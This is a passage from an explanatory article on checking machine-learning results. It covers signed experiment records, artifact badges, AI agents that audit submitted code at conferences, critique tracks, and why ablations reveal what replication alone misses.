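4. K-Veritas sends only the digest to an outside server. The server signs it with a secret key that the author never holds.
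5. The author submits the record and the signature. Anyone can recompute the digest and check the signature with the server's public key.

The signature of a record R is σ = Sign(Hash(R)). To pass off an altered record as the signed one, an author would have to forge the signature or find an altered record with the same hash, and both are practically impossible.

One public record of training a small language model with 15 million parameters includes a run time of 2 hours and 23 minutes, 7,200 hardware measurements and a final validation loss of 1.1907. Another record covers an evaluation that took only 1.8 seconds. According to its report, there were too few measurements to judge whether the hardware activity was consistent with a real run.

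K-Veritas can also help detect best-of-N selection, because the server logs every run when it ends, including failed ones. If the bird team published the best of ten seeds, the record would show ten runs. But the team could search for the best seed without K-Veritas and then use it to record only that run.

The signature shows that nobody has changed the record since the server signed it, but not that the record was true in the first place, because the server receives only 64 characters and the measuring takes place on the author's own computer. Keita and Homan concede that a tampered operating system could supply false measurements, but they argue that signed records would make faking a result harder. An author can now invent a result with a text editor, but with signed records would have to run a real computation or tamper with the operating system.

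The data never leaves a company's machines, which may ease concerns about secrecy. Keita and Homan also suggest a minimal version that discloses only the final scores, times, software versions and seeds. This would weaken the evidence, since a reader could not compare the result with the hardware activity.

Whoever runs the server would also gain influence over which results people believe. Keita and Homan want an independent non-profit to maintain the standard, several organizations to run servers, and conferences to treat the records as advisory. A server could also shut down, as Papers with Code, a popular website that linked papers to code, did in mid-2025. López-Moreno and colleagues report that many of its links to independent implementations were lost. Keita and Homan estimate that it would take three to eight years before conferences could require signed records. Their registry held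 43 records when they wrote.

### Badges for working code

In artifact review, volunteers examine a paper's code and data, and the paper earns badges if this material passes. López-Moreno and colleagues describe the five badges of the Association for Computing Machinery. Three mean, respectively, that the material is permanently available, works, and is easy to reuse. "Results Reproduced" means that other people obtained the results with the authors' material, and "Results Replicated" means that they did so without it, as in an independent reimplementation.

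Many systems conferences use these badges. OOPSLA, a conference on programming languages, invites authors to submit material once their paper is accepted and prints the badges on the paper's first page, according to SPLASH's *Call for Artifacts*. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR) has badges for shared data, shared code and independent reproductions. It also publishes reports by researchers who have built and tested a public version of a method from an earlier JAIR paper.

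Artifact review takes a lot of work. *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (2026) reports that success often depends less on the authors' instructions than on reviewers' improvised debugging. In *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025) found that only 39.2% of the code repositories from ICML 2024 had one of the two standard files that list the required software. They also warn that overly strict demands could lead authors to withhold their code.

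There is little evidence that artifact review improves the code and data released with papers. Keita and Homan cite a study of nearly 750 machine-learning papers at four leading security conferences. Only 40% came with code or data, and 44% of those worked. Introducing artifact committees made no statistically significant difference to either figure.

López-Moreno and colleagues propose that journals and conferences let outsiders earn badges for already published papers. A team that claims a replication would have to disclose any access to the original code, and asking an AI agent to translate the authors' program would not count. Partial attempts would earn no badge. This is a poor rule for finding undisclosed tricks, because a failed reimplementation is the best clue that a paper left something out. A paper whose reimplementation failed would look the same as one that nobody had tried to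 replicate.

### What conferences have automated

Reviewers are already overloaded. ICML 2026 required qualified authors to review other people's submissions, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). Conferences have therefore turned to AI, but mostly to read papers and reviews, not to check experiments:

| Venue | What the AI system did | Did it run code? |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2024 | Compared volunteers' checklist answers with their papers | No |
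| ICLR 2025 | Gave reviewers feedback on their reviews | No |
| AAAI 2026 | Wrote an extra review for 22,977 papers | No |
| ICLR 2026 | Screened papers before review | No |
| MLSys 2026 | Checked submitted code, and then the authors' repairs | Yes, though it only read the training logs for some papers |
| STAI-X 2026 | Ran the code behind figures and tables in 36 papers | Yes, for up to 30 minutes per result |

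*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that 27% of the reviewers who received automated feedback at ICLR 2025 changed their reviews, and that conferences rarely disclose this kind of automation. In an August talk, *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, Udell (2026) reported finding no system that reran the experiments of an entire conference.

Cost is one reason conferences don't rerun every submission. At SAI's estimate of $8,900 for the median ICML oral paper, rerunning all 23,918 main-track submissions to ICML 2026 would cost about $213 million. Typical submissions may be cheaper to rerun than oral papers, but the total would still be far more than a conference could afford.

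*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* describes how STAI-X, a small conference, kept the cost of checking results down with a time limit and help from authors. For each figure and table, authors listed the command that reproduces it, the expected output and any obstacles, such as private data. An AI agent then checked all 133 results. Human reviewers approved 20 complaints about ten papers, and 14 of the complaints involved missing code. STAI-X would not publish a paper until the complaints about it were resolved, and all ten teams updated their code.

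Limited time or resources prevented a full reproduction of 68 of the 133 results. Reviewers closed some complaints without doing a full run, once the authors had supplied the missing code.

The authors' instructions also narrowed where the agents looked. The researchers repeated the audit of the ten papers three times with the completed forms and three times with blank ones. For one table, the completed form pointed to saved results, and all three agents that had it looked there. An agent with a blank form traced the table back to the program that generated the data and found that the program's threshold differed from the one in the paper. So a form that saves an auditor time can also cause the auditor to miss an undisclosed choice, even if the authors filled it in honestly.

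Automated auditors also report problems that don't exist. In the contest to reproduce ICML 2026 papers, one replication compared running times in different units, so the organizers withdrew the claim that the original result was wrong. At STAI-X, an agent reported that a calculation was missing, but a human reviewer found it elsewhere in the code. STAI-X reduced the risk by having people approve every complaint before the authors saw it. Udell recommends letting authors respond before any finding circulates.

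Confidentiality is another obstacle. Udell found that several optimization journals prohibit reviewers from giving manuscripts to AI systems, and others allow it only if the system neither keeps the text nor trains on it. A journal could avoid this obstacle by running the audit itself with the authors' consent.

AI systems can also do part of a reviewer's work without deciding which papers to accept. Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested one such system, FactReview, on 35 papers. It lists a paper's claims, looks for related work and runs the released code. It is allowed to fix installation problems but not to change the method, data or baselines. Without the evidence from running code, its verdict changed on 17% of the claims. Reviewers who used FactReview took 58% less time and covered 99% of the main claims, compared with 87% without it. But the system found that only 4 of 435 claims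 conflicted with the evidence, so it has so far helped reviewers judge how well claims are supported much more than it has exposed false ones.

### Credit for people who check

Few researchers spend months on a replication if it doesn't help their careers. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge has offered some recognition since 2018. It is now an official NeurIPS track, which puts replications on the same program as new methods. Its 16 papers passed review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and their authors will present them in Sydney on December 10, 2026. The track covers very few of the thousands of papers published each year, and two of the papers it does cover were each the subject of two studies.

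A reproduction track may not suit a result that reproduces perfectly but has the wrong explanation, as PPO's did. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) proposes a separate track that would also accept papers challenging assumptions, baselines and interpretations. The conference would link each critique to the paper it criticizes and invite that paper's authors to take part in the review.

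One of their examples is a new optimizer that seemed to beat a widely used one, until a researcher found that the older optimizer had been badly tuned. The researcher thought the field wouldn't value a paper about this, so described it only on Twitter. Readers of the original paper would have had little chance of learning about the problem.

The main objections are that such a track could attract petty or hostile submissions and that critiques can be wrong too. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a critique of a defense against adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to fool a model. The critics had to revise their claims after finding errors in their own experiments. Schaeffer and colleagues would require critiques to address a paper's central claims, and they suggest several rounds of discussion with the original authors.

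The NeurIPS track already does part of this. Schaeffer and two co-authors won one of its Outstanding Paper awards for a critique of min-p sampling, a way of choosing a language model's next word. The AuditOwl study, which compared papers with their code, won the Best Paper award. But researchers still have to volunteer to do this work, and they will probably choose famous papers to check.

### When the authors don't know about the trick

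Suppose the bird team has forgotten that its code raises the learning rate slowly at the start. Its logs are genuine, its notebook gives 83.5%, the signature on its record is valid, and a volunteer who runs the code gets the same score. The team would pass every check and still report in its paper that the new layer adds 3.5 points, when it adds only 0.5.

| Check | Could it reveal the slow start? | Could it show that the layer adds little? |
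|---|---|---|
| Training logs | Yes, if a reviewer studies the learning-rate curve | No |
| Predictions and metric code | No | No |
| Signed record | Only if somebody reads the saved code | No |
| Badge for reproduced results | Only if somebody reads the code | No |
| Automated comparison of paper and code | Possibly, in a list of mostly harmless differences | No |
| Independent reimplementation | It would show that something is missing | Partly |
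| Ablation of the layer | It would show that something else raised the score | Yes |

The first five checks can confirm that the team's procedure produced 83.5% or list what the procedure contained, but none can show whether the layer or the slow start was responsible, because the score would be 83.5% either way. Telling the two explanations apart requires an experiment whose score would differ depending on which one is correct.

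An independent reimplementation can test a paper's explanation by accident. The second team builds only what the paper describes and scores 80.5%, where the explanation predicts 83.5%. The bird team can also test the explanation deliberately with an ablation, and when it removes the layer, the score falls only to 83.0%. The team doesn't need to know about the slow start to run this test, because both runs include it.

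Replication and ablation can both mislead. A second team may add learning-rate warmup out of habit, or use a library that does so by default, and then reproduce the result without noticing that the paper left warmup out. If the team gets a low score, the cause may be a bug in its own code. An ablation can mislead when the team removes one part without retuning the rest, as happened when PPO's designers removed clipping.

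Finding out which detail was responsible takes more computation. If a paper has 26 unspecified details, about the average that Wang and colleagues' agents recorded, switching off each one separately with five seeds would take 130 runs. Testing every combination would take 2²⁶, or about 67 million, runs even with one seed each. Almost no one could afford even 130 training runs of a large language model.

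Automated audits can help narrow down what to check. Udell's audits rebuild a paper's experiments from the text, run the authors' code separately and compare the two. This takes about 40 minutes per paper, though optimization experiments need unusually little compute. Experts have yet to judge most of the 1,105 possible problems the audits found in 50 papers. But when Udell's team first tried the method on its own work, the audit found that the code adjusted an algorithm's settings during the run, a step the team's paper had left out. To learn how much of the algorithm's performance came from that step, somebody would still have to switch it off and rerun the experiments.
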